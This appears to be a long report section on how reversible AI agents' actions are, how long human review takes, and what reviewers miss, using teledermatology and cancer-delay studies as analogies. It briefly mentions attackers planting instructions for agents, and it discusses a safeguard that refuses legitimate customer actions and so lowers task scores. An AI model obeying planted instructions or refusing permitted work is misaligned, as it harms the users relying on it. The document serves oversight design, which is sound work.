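Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent's edit is undone after a colleague has changed the same file. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's newer work in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the colleague had changed a different paragraph. Where both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then matched its state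 before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have shown a perfect recovery.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using agents that modify their own software. In 300 tasks, a legitimate change followed the agent's change, and the system then had to undo the agent's change while keeping the later one.

| Method | Later change elsewhere | Later change in the same part |
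|---|---|---|
| Restore everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only what the agent touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Undo program written by a model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Saving less works better here, if somebody knows exactly what the agent changed. Even then, undo failed in almost half the tasks once another change had been made to the same part, such as adding a second new item to the same list.

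Sometimes later work also builds on the mistake. *Baseline* (2025) defines selective undo as reaching the state that would have existed if one past operation had never happened but all the later ones had. That is hard when the later ones used its result. In *CoAgent* (2026), Lyu, Zhang and colleagues recorded one agent repairing three services that ran a faulty software version, while another prepared a trial release by copying the version from one of them. The second agent copied it about two seconds before the repair, so the trial release kept the fault, although both agents reported success.

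An action therefore becomes harder to undo as time passes. As a rough model, suppose other people and agents change a record at random, once a day on average. The chance that nobody has changed it after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/24), which is 96% after one hour, 72% after eight and 7% after the 63 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. People make most of their edits during working hours, so the weekend figure is too low for an office, but not for a system with many agents working through the weekend.

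Some undo windows also have a fixed end, when a provider empties the trash or a bank settles a payment. Either way, if the agent acts before review, the review and any undo must be finished before the window closes. Railway's 48-hour window would be too short for the accounts reviewer who leaves at six on Friday and returns at nine on Monday. If the agent acted just after the reviewer left, the window would close on Sunday evening.

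Holding an action for review doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because the facts can change while the action waits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes to publish a dataset after reading that it passed validation. If a later validation fails, the proposal is no longer safe. But a routine audit entry also changes the dataset's version number, so software that rejects every action on a dataset whose version number has changed will block safe actions too. When a reviewer approves a held action, the software should check again whether the reason for approving it still applies.

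### Compensation and its price

A refund or an apology tries to make up for a mistake without undoing it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes instead of five. Some actions leave the world unchanged (the paper calls these idempotent), and some have an exact inverse, as creating a file does. Others are compensable, like buying a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee, or irreversible, like settling a financial transaction. The paper proves that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation. The proof follows directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it implies that although a better model may make fewer mistakes, it cannot make a given mistake easier to undo. That requires changing the tools or the workflow, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving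 the irreversible step to the end.

Their classes don't account for who undoes the action. A file that the agent can restore itself and one that takes a support ticket and three days to restore could both count as reversible, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would put the first in R1 and the second in R3. The difference matters for a review rule because those three days count against the undo window.

The two schemes also disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate screens, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. The right classification seems to depend on what the email contains. A correction largely repairs a wrong delivery date if it arrives before the customer takes the day off work,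 but it does not help a customer whose medical details went to a stranger. If software cannot reliably tell such emails apart, R4 is the safer default.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) replace fixed classes with a score between 0 and 1. Before each call that would change something, their program uses a human-written list of inverses and the current state of the system to search for a sequence of steps that would undo it. A step with an exact inverse scores *w*, the writer's confidence in that entry. If the inverse works only under some condition, the step scores *w* when the condition holds and zero otherwise. A compensable step scores *w* × (1 − loss), and an irreversible step or an external side effect scores zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses any call that scores below 0.80. For example, if *w* is 0.95 and the fee for cancelling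 a booking counts as a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76 and the program refuses the booking.

Checking the current state is better than relying on a fixed label, since an order may be cancellable in the morning but not in the afternoon. Using the lowest step's score for the whole sequence is less convincing for compensation. Ten bookings that each lose 10% on cancellation would score 0.9 at full confidence and pass, although the company might have to pay ten fees.

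Kang and colleagues tested the program on simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three industries. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Four models improved on airline tasks, but only one improved on retail tasks, where gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure whether the agent completed its tasks, not how much harm the program prevented. A likely reason some scores fell is that some customers need something irreversible, and an agent that refuses cannot help them. When an action has a low reversibility score, involving a person is probably better than refusing outright.

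### Making an action reversible

Research on agents has paid relatively little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found that the research focuses more on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it. Older techniques from databases and software release can help with recovery.

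**Drafts.** The agent prepares the change somewhere it has no effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a whole task, keeping file changes in a shadow copy and messages in an outbox until a program has checked everything together. Checking the whole task catches problems that no single step reveals. For example, an agent may read a log containing a password, summarise the log, and post the summary to colleagues. Each step looks routine, but together they could expose the password. In 45 risky workflows, methods based on existing defences stopped 14 violations before they took effect, while Cordon stopped all 45. Discarding a failed task's changes took a median of about four milliseconds.

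**Delayed sending and deletion.** The agent issues a command that takes effect later. Unlike with a hold, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days, long enough for a reviewer to return from most holidays. The delay is useful only if a reviewer looks before it ends. It also needs to cover every route to the same action, as Railway found.

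If an agent changes a setting from 30 to 60, the software can restore the 30 only if it saved that value beforehand. Before a write runs, Lyu and colleagues require it to register an operation that would undo it. Waghmare and Sufi would withhold an edit unless the software confirms that it has saved the earlier version. The saved copy must also be out of reach of the agent's command, unlike the PocketOS backups.

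In a **staged rollout**, the agent applies a change to a small group and waits for review before continuing. If it plans to email new prices to 20,000 customers and starts with 1% of them, a mistake reaches only 200 people. The agent can't unsend those 200 emails, but it can still correct or cancel the other 19,800.

None of these methods can take back information that an outsider has already read. *Task-State Governance* sensibly requires the undo screen to mark effects the software cannot reverse, because a reviewer who sees an "undo" button will otherwise assume it undoes everything.

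Making an action reversible also removes a reason to review it. In the replay by Waghmare and Sufi, saving files first would have removed 15 approval requests, 14 of them in runs where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The files could have been recovered, but only if somebody later noticed something wrong with them.

### Six actions of a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. At 5 p.m., the agent takes the six actions below. The times and fees are invented, and a real shop would get them from its warehouse, courier and payment provider.

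| Action | Class | Who can undo it | Undo window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | R0 | Nobody needs to | Not applicable |
| Change the delivery address on an unshipped order | R1 | The agent, by writing back the old address | 2 hours, until the warehouse hands the parcel over |
| Book a courier to collect a return | R2 | The agent, for a €4 fee | 25 hours, until 18:00 the next day |
| Close a customer's account | R3 | An administrator, from the trash | 30 days |
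| Pay a €60 refund at once | R3 | The customer, by sending the money back | None that the shop controls |
| Email an order history to an outside address | R4 | Nobody | None |

A reviewer reads the log at nine the next morning and can reverse a mistake by ten, so the review delay is 17 hours. By then, the courier booking and the account closure can still be reversed, but the address change cannot. The parcel has left and recovering it depends on the delivery company, so the address change, which was R1 at five o'clock, is now R3. Given how long each action stays reversible, it seems the account closure could be reviewed the next morning, provided a night without access does the customer little harm, while the address change needs either a quicker reviewer or a later handover. If class were the only guide, the agent would probably have been allowed to change the address freely but required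 to ask before closing the account.

The shop can also change how long the agent has to undo an action. If it pays refunds in a batch at noon each day, the agent can withdraw a five o'clock refund for the next 19 hours, two hours more than the reviewer needs. The email would have to stay in drafts until the reviewer had read it. Delaying it by half an hour would not help, because nobody looks at the log that evening.

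## How long review takes and what waiting costs

An undo window helps only if the whole review fits inside it, and a reviewer's reply time is a poor guide to how long the whole review takes. In the 2018 fiscal year, the Puget Sound branch of the US veterans' health service answered 12,563 store-and-forward teledermatology consultations in a mean of 1.1 days. *Handoff Delays in Teledermatology Lengthen Timeline of Care for Veterans With Melanoma* (Byrne and colleagues, 2025) covers melanoma cases from 2006 to 2013. The median time from the first record of the tumour to its removal was 73 days for 87 patients who came through teledermatology and 58 days for 107 patients seen face to face.

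Part of the extra time came from handoffs between clinicians or clinics. Handoffs added a median of 6 days and a mean of 12, so a few patients must have waited much longer than the rest. We can't subtract the one-day reply time from the 73 days and attribute the rest to everyone other than the dermatologists, because the reply times and the melanoma cases come from different years, and dermatologists may have answered more slowly in the earlier period.

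The study also has evidence in teledermatology's favour. Some of the face-to-face patients had started in a dermatology clinic and needed no referral. When Byrne and colleagues excluded them, the difference in waiting time disappeared, so teledermatology seems to have been slower only than starting in a dermatology clinic. Despite the extra weeks, the teledermatology patients did not have a worse mix of invasive tumours than the patients who started in a clinic, although 87 patients are too few to rule out a small effect.

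### Where the days go

In the Waikato region of New Zealand, a GP who suspects skin cancer can attach photographs to the referral or send the patient to a nurse-led clinic that takes better ones. Either way, a dermatologist reviews the photographs later. *Remote Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Jones, Jameson and Oakley, 2021) compared the two routes.

| Median days | GP's photographs, 2020 | Imaging clinic, 2020 | Imaging clinic, 2016 |
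|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an imaging appointment | None | 26 | 43 |
| Referral to advice | 4 | 42 | 50 |
| Advice to treatment | 21.5 | 45 | 60 |

The clinic's patients spent most of the time before the advice waiting for an appointment. After the advice, they joined a hospital waiting list for surgery, while GPs who had sent their own photographs arranged the surgery themselves, sometimes privately within days. So a faster response from the dermatologist would not have helped either group much.

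Jones and colleagues put the saving in time to treatment at 90.5 days compared with 2016, but they subtract 21.5 days, counted from the advice, from 112 days, counted from acceptance of the referral. Counting both from the referral gives a saving of roughly 86 days. The error matters little here, but the choice of starting point can determine whether the same patients count as late or early. *Waiting time interpretations*, a study of 4,172 radiotherapy patients in Sweden, found that treatment most often began four to five weeks after referral, one to two weeks after the department's soft deadline and a week before its hard one.

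Gao and Oakley (2023), in *Teledermatology for Enhancing Skin Cancer Diagnosis and Management*, timed the GP-photograph route during its first six months, in 2017. In a sample of ten referrals, the dermatologist needed six minutes on average. The advice arrived after a mean of 1.02 days, and the action it recommended followed a mean of 64.8 days after the referral. The wait depended heavily on the kind of action:

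| Action | Cases | Median days from referral | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a medicine | 35 | 2.4 | 153.6 |
| Biopsy | 11 | 25.2 | 178.6 |
| Cut the lesion out | 67 | 67.9 | 374.5 |

If the dermatologist had read twice as fast, it would have saved each patient three minutes. Moving surgery from plastic surgeons (a mean wait of 108 days) to GPs (44 days) could have saved two months for lesions simple enough for a GP to remove. These mean waits are probably too low, because 11 lesions were still on a waiting list for surgery when the study ended, so the averages leave them out. In another 41 of the 189 cases with actionable advice, the records suggest that nobody followed the advice, so those reviews were never finished.

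E-consult services mostly publish the time to the specialist's reply. Typical figures range from a median of under a day in Ottawa's children's specialties to a limit of seven days in the Quebec service described in *Improving the Referral Process, Timeliness, Effectiveness, and Equity of Access* (Nabelsi, Lévesque-Chouinard and colleagues, 2019). The Quebec software logs the reply time, the time spent on the consultation and the closing of the case, but not the day the patient starts the new drug.

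### What a day of waiting costs

Judging the harm of a delay requires an estimate of urgency, because a 70-day wait matters much more for a melanoma than for a wart. Cancer researchers usually estimate urgency with a hazard ratio, which compares the death rate of people who waited for treatment with that of people treated sooner. A hazard ratio of 1.08 means the death rate is 8% higher among those who waited.

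In *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay*, Hanna, King and colleagues (2020) pooled 34 studies of seven cancers, not including melanoma, with 1.27 million patients. Each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. They assume that the effect compounds, so for breast cancer, at 8% per four weeks, the death rate would be 17% higher after an eight-week delay and 26% higher after twelve weeks.

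Anyone setting a rule also needs to know the absolute increase in deaths. Hanna and colleagues assume that 12% of breast cancer patients die when there is no delay. At a hazard ratio of 1.08, the share becomes 1 − 0.88^1.08, or 12.9%, which is about nine more deaths per 1,000 patients for a four-week delay. A twelve-week delay adds about 29. The data don't support converting the four-week figure into a daily risk of one extra death per 3,000 patients (nine divided by 28), because the waits in the studies mostly ran from about four to sixteen weeks. Hanna and colleagues warn against extending the curve outside that range or using it to find a safe minimum, although they do calculate a figure for two weeks.

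*Determination of the impact of melanoma surgical timing on survival* (Conic, Cabrera and colleagues, 2018) is the largest melanoma study cited here, with 153,218 American patients. Among those with stage I disease, the earliest of the three stages studied, the death rate rose with the time from biopsy to surgery.

| Days from biopsy to surgery | Hazard ratio, stage I |
|---|---|
| Under 30 | 1 (comparison group) |
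| 30 to 59 | 1.05 |
| 60 to 89 | 1.16 |
| 90 to 119 | 1.29 |
| 120 or more | 1.41 |

There are two reasons to doubt that waiting caused the extra deaths. Timing made no difference in stages II and III, where the tumours are more dangerous. The study also counts deaths from any cause, and stage I melanoma seldom kills. If melanoma caused one in ten of the deaths among promptly treated patients, melanoma deaths would have to rise about fivefold to raise the overall ratio to 1.41. More likely, some of the people who waited longest did so because they were already ill with something else.

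*Implications of wait times for sentinel node biopsy on melanoma disease progression* (Breeze, Heaton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,625 patients at an English hospital who were waiting for surgery that included a biopsy of the lymph nodes a melanoma tends to reach first. The cancer visibly spread before surgery in 4 of the 1,170 patients who waited up to 90 days (0.3%) and in 7 of the 455 who waited longer (1.5%). But the second group waited about twice as long (a median of 117 days against 57), so any spread had about twice as long to become visible. Per day of waiting, the second group's rate was only about double the first's, and with 11 cases in all, chance could easily produce that difference.

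They also recommend surgery within 68 days of diagnosis. Among patients treated after 2016, five-year survival from melanoma was 97.8% for those who had surgery within 68 days and 91.2% for those who waited longer. However, Breeze and colleagues chose 68 days by searching the data for the cut-off that best separated patients who survived from those who died, and the usual 90-day cut-off showed no significant difference. A cut-off chosen this way nearly always separates patients less well in a new group, and this one is based on 29 deaths. The finding that tumour deposits in the lymph nodes were larger after long waits (a median of 2.95 mm against 1.40 mm) seems more trustworthy, because it doesn't depend on the choice of 68 days.

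Three recent meta-analyses estimate the effect of a twelve-week treatment delay on deaths. *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes* gives a hazard ratio of 1.39, and *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* gives the same figure for all its studies combined. *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* gives 1.01. Taken literally, this last figure means that lung cancer treatment can wait three months, though few patients would accept that delay.

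### Why the estimates mislead

Doctors often treat the sickest patients first, which can hide the harm from waiting or even make waiting look helpful. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with severe disease and 100 with mild disease. If it treated everyone immediately, 50 of the severe patients and 10 of the mild ones would die, and a two-month wait would add five deaths to either group. The clinic treats the severe patients immediately and lets the others wait. A researcher finds 50 deaths among the patients treated immediately and 15 among those who waited, even though waiting caused five of those 15 deaths.

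Soppe, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Timing and Ovarian Cancer Survival*, found this pattern in 2,359 American patients. The death rate was lowest for women diagnosed about 80 days after first seeing a clinician about symptoms. It was 29% higher for those diagnosed at 10 days and 13% higher for those diagnosed at 360 days, though the 13% difference could be due to chance. A third of the women in the fastest-diagnosed quarter had first gone to an emergency department, compared with about a sixth of the others. When Soppe and colleagues fitted a straight line to the same data, the higher death rates at short and long delays cancelled out, and delay appeared to make no difference.

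Leaving out the patients who die soonest doesn't fully solve the problem. *Can we assess Cancer Waiting Time targets with cancer survival?* used data from England and still found worse survival among faster-treated patients after excluding everyone who died within 90 days. The lung cancer result may have the same cause. *Actionable diagnostic delay in primary malignant bone tumors* notes that "a null association does not prove that avoidable delay is harmless".

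The bias can also run the other way, when frail patients wait because doctors need to make them fit for surgery. Hip fractures are a useful test because researchers have run randomised trials as well as observational studies. *Timing Matters in Hip Fracture Surgery* pooled observational studies of 191,873 patients and found 26% lower odds of death after early surgery. *Accelerated Care of Patients with Hip Fractures is Associated with Lower Risk* (Shah, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) pooled three randomised trials with 3,430 patients, in which the faster route brought surgery forward by about 12 hours. On the faster route 10.3% of patients died, compared with 10.9% on the ordinary one, a difference well within chance, though the faster route did cut delirium by about a quarter. The trials suggest that some of the 26% came from differences between the patients who waited and those who didn't.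 They don't refute the observational studies, because patients on the ordinary route typically had surgery within about a day, and no trial tested a three-day wait.

A company that studies its own review logs will meet the same problem. Reviewers open the alarming requests first, so the requests they answer fastest will tend to have the worst outcomes. Hanna and colleagues rightly regard a randomized trial of delays as inappropriate for cancer treatment, but a company can run one without an ethics committee for low-stakes actions such as tidying a contact list. It can choose at random whether each action waits one hour or eight, and compare the complaints, missed dates and extra costs.

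### Fast cases inside a slow average

Even an unbiased average can be wrong for an individual case. *The Clinical Utility of Teledermatology in Triaging and Diagnosing Skin Malignancies* (2024) describes three men with rare or aggressive skin cancers whose clinicians requested teledermatology consultations at one American hospital. Day 1 is the day of the request.

| Patient | Dermatologist reads images | Biopsy | Next step |
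|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel cell carcinoma, hand | Day 2 | Day 34 | Surgical consultation, day 44 |
| Melanoma, flank | Day 3 | Day 6 | Surgical consultation, day 24 |
| Atypical fibroxanthoma, ear | Day 2 | Day 33 | Surgery, day 64 |

The average biopsy took place on day 24, but none of these three took place close to that day. The melanoma was prioritised because the photographs showed a plaque of several colours with a red lump in the middle, and the patient had noticed it changing. The Merkel cell carcinoma is also an aggressive cancer, but it was a small pink bump that had caused no symptoms in six months, and the patient waited 28 days longer for a biopsy. The hospital picked these cases to show that the service is useful, so they don't show how often this happens, and the report doesn't establish that the wait did harm. Still, a dermatologist who sorts pink bumps by their average urgency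 will make the rare dangerous one wait with the rest.

The same thing can happen with an agent's requests to change customers' delivery addresses. Most might wait until morning with little harm, but one might be for a refrigerated medicine that leaves the warehouse in an hour. An average over all address changes wouldn't reflect that urgency, so the agent should attach the dispatch time to each request.

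### Three shapes of waiting cost

Urgency is easier to estimate once someone has decided how the harm from waiting changes over time. If the harm is **flat**, waiting longer adds none. If it shows **steady growth**, each hour adds about the same amount, so a delay of *t* hours causes *r* × *t* in harm, where *r* is the harm per hour. If there is a **sudden deadline**, waiting causes no harm until time *D* and then a fixed amount *L*. The clinical examples below are a benign mole awaiting a dermatologist (flat), breast cancer awaiting surgery (roughly steady over a few months), and a question about whether to stop a blood thinner before an operation on Thursday (a deadline). In the agent examples, the agent proposes each action at six on Friday evening, and the amounts are invented.

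| Shape | Clinical example | Agent example | Cost after 1 hour | After 17 hours | After 63 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Benign mole | Merge duplicate entries in a contact list | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Steady growth | Breast cancer before surgery | Shut down a forgotten server that costs €2 an hour | €2 | €34 | €126 |
| Sudden deadline | Blood thinner before an operation | Pay an invoice while an €800 discount lasts, until midnight on Sunday | €0 | €0 | €800 |

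The €800 loss in the third row comes from missing a deadline, so it shouldn't be averaged over the wait. A 50-hour review costs nothing, and a 55-hour review costs the whole €800. Spreading the loss over 63 hours gives nearly €13 an hour, which wrongly suggests that a 50-hour review costs about €635 and that a slightly faster reviewer saves a little money. For a deadline, the useful figure is the share of reviews that finish in time.

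The harm from waiting often combines these shapes. According to *Hip fracture surgery within 24 hours*, exact timing made no significant difference to one-year mortality among patients who had surgery under a 24-hour policy, while an earlier meta-analysis linked waits beyond 48 hours to nearly double the odds of death. The harm seems to stay level at first and then rise. The Friday invoice is probably similar, since paying an hour late costs nothing and the losses begin with the first missed delivery.

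Of the three shapes, people should be slowest to accept a flat one, because a line can look flat when there are too few data to show a slope. *Analysis of Time Between Skin Lesion and Lymph Node Biopsies* found that among 642 melanoma patients, cancer in the lymph nodes was no more common when surgery came 61 to 90 days after diagnosis than when it came within 30. But only 66 patients had waited that long, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% lower odds to 61% higher.

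The quickest way to find out how long an agent's action can wait is usually to start by asking the person who runs the process what would go wrong if it came an hour late, the next morning or the following week. If the first two delays would do no harm but the third would lose the contract, there is a deadline between the next morning and the following week. The next step is to find its date and have the agent include it in the request.

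### A timing sheet for an agent

Measuring the review delay requires five timestamps per action. In the example below, an online shop holds price changes for review. Late on a Thursday afternoon, an agent at the shop proposes correcting the price of a product that is selling for €5 too little.

| Stage | When the software records the time | Example | Since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent requests the action | Thursday 16:50 | |
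| Queued | The request reaches the reviewer's list with the records she needs | Thursday 17:20 | 30 minutes |
| Opened | The reviewer starts reading | Friday 09:40 | 16 hours 20 minutes |
| Decided | She approves or rejects it | Friday 09:46 | 6 minutes |
| Carried out | The new price appears in the shop | Friday 12:00 | 2 hours 14 minutes |

The review delay is 19 hours and 10 minutes, and the reviewer spent 0.5% of it reading. If the shop sells two of these products an hour around the clock, the delay costs about €192. A better screen that halved her reading time would save 50 cents. Updating prices at ten o'clock instead of noon would save €20, and someone who checked the list before going home on Thursday could save most of the rest, though that may require more reviewers.

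If the reviewer asks a question instead of deciding, the software should record the question and the answer in separate rows and keep the original proposal time. Restarting the clock at each reply would make a four-day exchange look like several short ones. The clock should also run through nights and weekends, because a supplier may wait 63 hours or more for a decision that takes "one working day".

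When the agent acts before review, "carried out" moves up to the second row, and the sheet needs a final row for when any correction takes effect, which is the time to compare with the undo window.

The shop should keep a separate sheet for each kind of action, since in New Zealand a prescription and an operation from the same six-minute reading were more than two months apart. Each sheet should show the median wait, the slowest 5% of requests and the requests that are still open. Leaving out the open requests would understate waits most in the weeks when review is going worst, because the requests that have waited longest would be missing.

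## What a reviewer working from a record misses

A reviewer can finish well within the undo window and still approve a mistake, either because she misjudges the evidence in the record or because the evidence she needs was never recorded. In the second case, more skill or time won't help her. A sharper photograph of a patient's hand helps a dermatologist judge a mole there, but it won't show her the melanoma on his back.

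### Misjudging the photograph

*Diagnostic accuracy of teledermatology for skin diseases* (Martyin, Meznerics and colleagues, 2026) pooled 139 studies that compared remote diagnoses with in-person diagnoses or tissue results. The remote diagnosis matched in 76% of cases across all skin conditions and in 73% of skin cancer cases. For skin cancers, agreement was 80% with dermoscopy, which photographs the skin through a lit magnifier, and 67% without it.

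Dermatologists disagree even when they see the patient in person, so photographs explain only part of the mismatch in one case out of four. In the same meta-analysis, dermatologists who saw the patient in person agreed with each other 85% of the time, and those working from photographs agreed with each other 75% of the time.

For skin cancer, the pooled sensitivity was 94% and the specificity (the share of harmless lesions that the dermatologist clears) was 82%. Among 1,000 lesions with 50 cancers, a dermatologist with these rates would miss three cancers and flag about 170 harmless lesions. But the studies vary widely, and the 95% interval for specificity is 65% to 99%.

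Remote review did less well on biopsy decisions in a smaller study. In *The utility of teledermatology in the evaluation of skin lesions*, Clarke, Reichenberg and colleagues (2023) sent teledermatologists the histories and photographs of 308 lesions from 206 clinic patients. Compared with the clinic's own decisions, the remote readers had a sensitivity of 0.71, so they would have left alone nearly three in ten of the lesions that the clinic wanted to biopsy. Many biopsied lesions turn out to be harmless, so this doesn't mean they would have missed three in ten cancers. The study also treated the clinic's decision as correct, so every disagreement counted as an error by the remote readers, a bias that Jones and Oakley mention in their 2023 review.

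The cases that Lee and Stavert collected suggest why readers go wrong. Of 99 patients who had both a remote and an in-person consultation, seven received an in-person diagnosis that the teledermatologist had not listed. The man with shingles was one. Another had three pink bumps beside a tattoo, and the photograph showed little of the surrounding arm. The teledermatologist did not list ringworm, and the patient was given a steroid cream. Three weeks later the bumps had become a scaly ring, and a skin scraping showed fungus. In other cases the referring clinician had left out the patient's history or skipped a simple test, or the dermatologist needed to feel the skin.

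One of the seven teledermatologists gave no diagnosis. The magnified images of a dark spot on a man's nose were out of focus and there were no ordinary photographs, so the dermatologist asked to see him. A biopsy found a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that seldom spreads. The case counts as discordant, but the best answer available was that the images weren't good enough for a diagnosis.

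### The right action without the right diagnosis

Between July 2009 and December 2011, dermatologists in the veterans' health service in the north-western United States read photographs from 7,960 patients. Within a year of the consultation, pathologists had diagnosed 61 of the photographed lesions as new melanomas. The dermatologists had listed melanoma as a possibility for 45 of them (74%) but recommended an immediate biopsy for 57 (93%). So they recommended an immediate biopsy for at least 12 melanomas that they had not listed as possible melanomas.

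A biopsy is the correct next step for many different diagnoses, so the reader only has to recognise that the lesion is worrying, and the biopsy then identifies it. In New Zealand, Jones and colleagues found 11 lesions that dermatologists had judged likely to be benign but that proved malignant. The dermatologists had recommended no further management for only two of them. For others they advised monitoring, an in-person review, or removal to be sure.

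Even so, the median time to biopsy was 18 days longer when the veterans' dermatologists did not list melanoma in their diagnosis. The 93% is also probably too high. The study counted a melanoma only if somebody biopsied it within a year, so it may have missed melanomas that a reader dismissed for good. And with four mismanaged cases out of 61, the true share of mismanaged cases could be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

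The same logic can make an agent's reviewer more reliable. A reviewer who sees an invoice with changed bank details doesn't need to know whether the cause is fraud, a typing error or a supplier that has switched banks, because phoning the supplier on a number the company already had is right in all three cases. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", she has to guess, so it should have a third button that keeps the action on hold and requests a specific check, as a doctor would order a biopsy. Each check takes time and effort, and a reviewer who requests one for every action is no longer judging which actions need it.

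Once the payment is safe, the reviewer's diagnosis of the error matters more. Suppose she rejects a payment as a duplicate when the agent has in fact been reading account numbers from the wrong document. She has stopped one bad payment but will let the next one through. Her rejection can take effect at once, but somebody should check her explanation before anyone closes the case.

### Cancers nobody photographed

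The count of 61 includes only melanomas that appeared in a photograph. To find any others, someone has to examine the rest of the patient.

Viola and colleagues studied 400 American veterans, each referred to a dermatologist for a single suspicious lesion. The dermatologists found 149 skin cancers, 61 of which were not in the referred lesion, according to MDedge's *Many Malignant Lesions Found Incidentally in Referred Patients*. About one in ten of those 61 was a melanoma, based on the percentage in Medical Xpress (2011).

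The largest of the British studies, *Identification of Incidental Skin Cancers Among Adults Referred to Dermatologists* (Omara, Wen and colleagues, 2020), covers 4,726 patients who had a full skin examination at urgent clinics in London and Oxford. *High rate of incidental detection of skin cancer following teledermatology consultation* (Tejasvi, Trupiano and colleagues, 2023) covers 181 veterans in Michigan who had a biopsy after a remote consultation. *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals* (Eid, Elaribi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 201 patients whom a Welsh service chose to see in person.

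| Study | Patients | Cancers in the referred or photographed lesions | Cancers elsewhere | Share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viola and colleagues, from MDedge | 400 | 88 | 61 | 41% |
| Omara and colleagues | 4,726 | 875 | 242 | 22% |
| Tejasvi and colleagues | 181 | 96 | 81 | 46% |
| Eid and colleagues | 201 | 57 | 24 | 30% |

These patients had an unusually high risk of a second cancer. The veterans were mostly older white men, every patient in Michigan had a lesion that warranted a biopsy, and the Welsh service sent frail and high-risk patients to the clinic. Most of the extra cancers were also slow-growing. In London and Oxford, 197 of the 242 were basal cell carcinomas and 25 were melanomas. But in Michigan, six of the eight melanomas were outside the photographs, all on the back, chest or abdomen, where clothes cover the skin.

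A cancer outside the photograph may still be found. If the photographed lesion looks suspicious, the patient comes in for a biopsy, and a dermatologist may then look at the rest of his skin. The greater risk is to patients whose photographed lesion is harmless, because nobody calls them in. In Viola's study, such patients had 12 of the 61 incidental cancers, and those 12 made up 8% of all the cancers. In London and Oxford, they had 61 of the 242 incidental cancers, about 5% of all the cancers. These percentages estimate what a photograph-only service would permanently miss better than the 41% and 22% in the table do, provided that the service checks the rest of the skin of everyone it calls in. But Omara and colleagues point out that some services book patients directly for surgery on the photographed lesion.

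Gerhardt, Foels and colleagues (2021) show how this gap arises in practice in *Assessing the Diagnostic Accuracy of Teledermatology Consultations*. A veterans' clinic in Tampa assessed 1,286 patients remotely and later saw 809 of them in person. Of those, 68 (8.4%) had a further malignant lesion, and nine had a further melanoma. The clinic did not call in the other 477 because the teledermatologist was confident about treating them remotely. In London and Oxford, 1.7% of patients with a harmless referred lesion had a cancer elsewhere. At that rate, about eight of the 477 had one that nobody looked for. The real number could well be higher among veterans. *Incidental lesions found in veterans referred to dermatology* found an incidental cancer in 6.9% of 17,174 patients in Minneapolis.

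New Zealand's figures are harder to use. *Are We Missing Something?* (Jones and Oakley, 2021) reports at least one additional lesion of concern in 20% of patients whose GPs had sent photographs and 24% of those from the nurse-led imaging clinic. But only 41 and 91 patients in the two groups saw a specialist afterwards. If the percentages refer to those patients, as seems likely, they represent about 8 and 22 people. A more useful figure comes from the nurses, who saw patients in person and noticed additional lesions worth imaging in 78 of 400.

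An in-person visit also misses these cancers if the dermatologist looks only at the referred lesion. Omara and colleagues cite a survey of 464 dermatologists in which 30% said they examined the whole skin of every patient, and 42% said they lacked the time. But a dermatologist in the room can widen the examination beyond the lesion in two to six minutes, whereas one with a photograph of a hand cannot. Tejasvi and colleagues suggest that referring clinicians examine or photograph patients from the waist up, or do both.

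### The agent's report as a photograph

A reviewer who sees only what an agent reports misses things in the same way. Suppose the supplier agent asks her to approve an invoice. Earlier in the same run, it changed another supplier's contact address because a reminder had bounced, but the request doesn't mention that change. She checks the invoice carefully, finds it correct and approves it without examining the rest of the run, so she never sees the address change.

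A reviewer of AI actions has one advantage over a dermatologist who works from photographs. Nobody can widen a photograph after the patient has gone home, but software can log every tool call and keep the log for later. The important line in that log is still hard to find.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models find such lines on a person's behalf. One test uses 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The model has to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. Given the raw log, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Sun and colleagues then grouped the log into units, each linking what the user had asked for, what the agent did and how it responded, with pointers back to the original text. Every model did better with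 the grouped log, citing correct evidence in 37% to 61% of sessions.

For three of the models working from raw logs, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. So it is much better to give a reviewer a well-organised record, with the full log available to check, than the log alone. People may handle long logs differently from models, but it would be surprising if they did much better.

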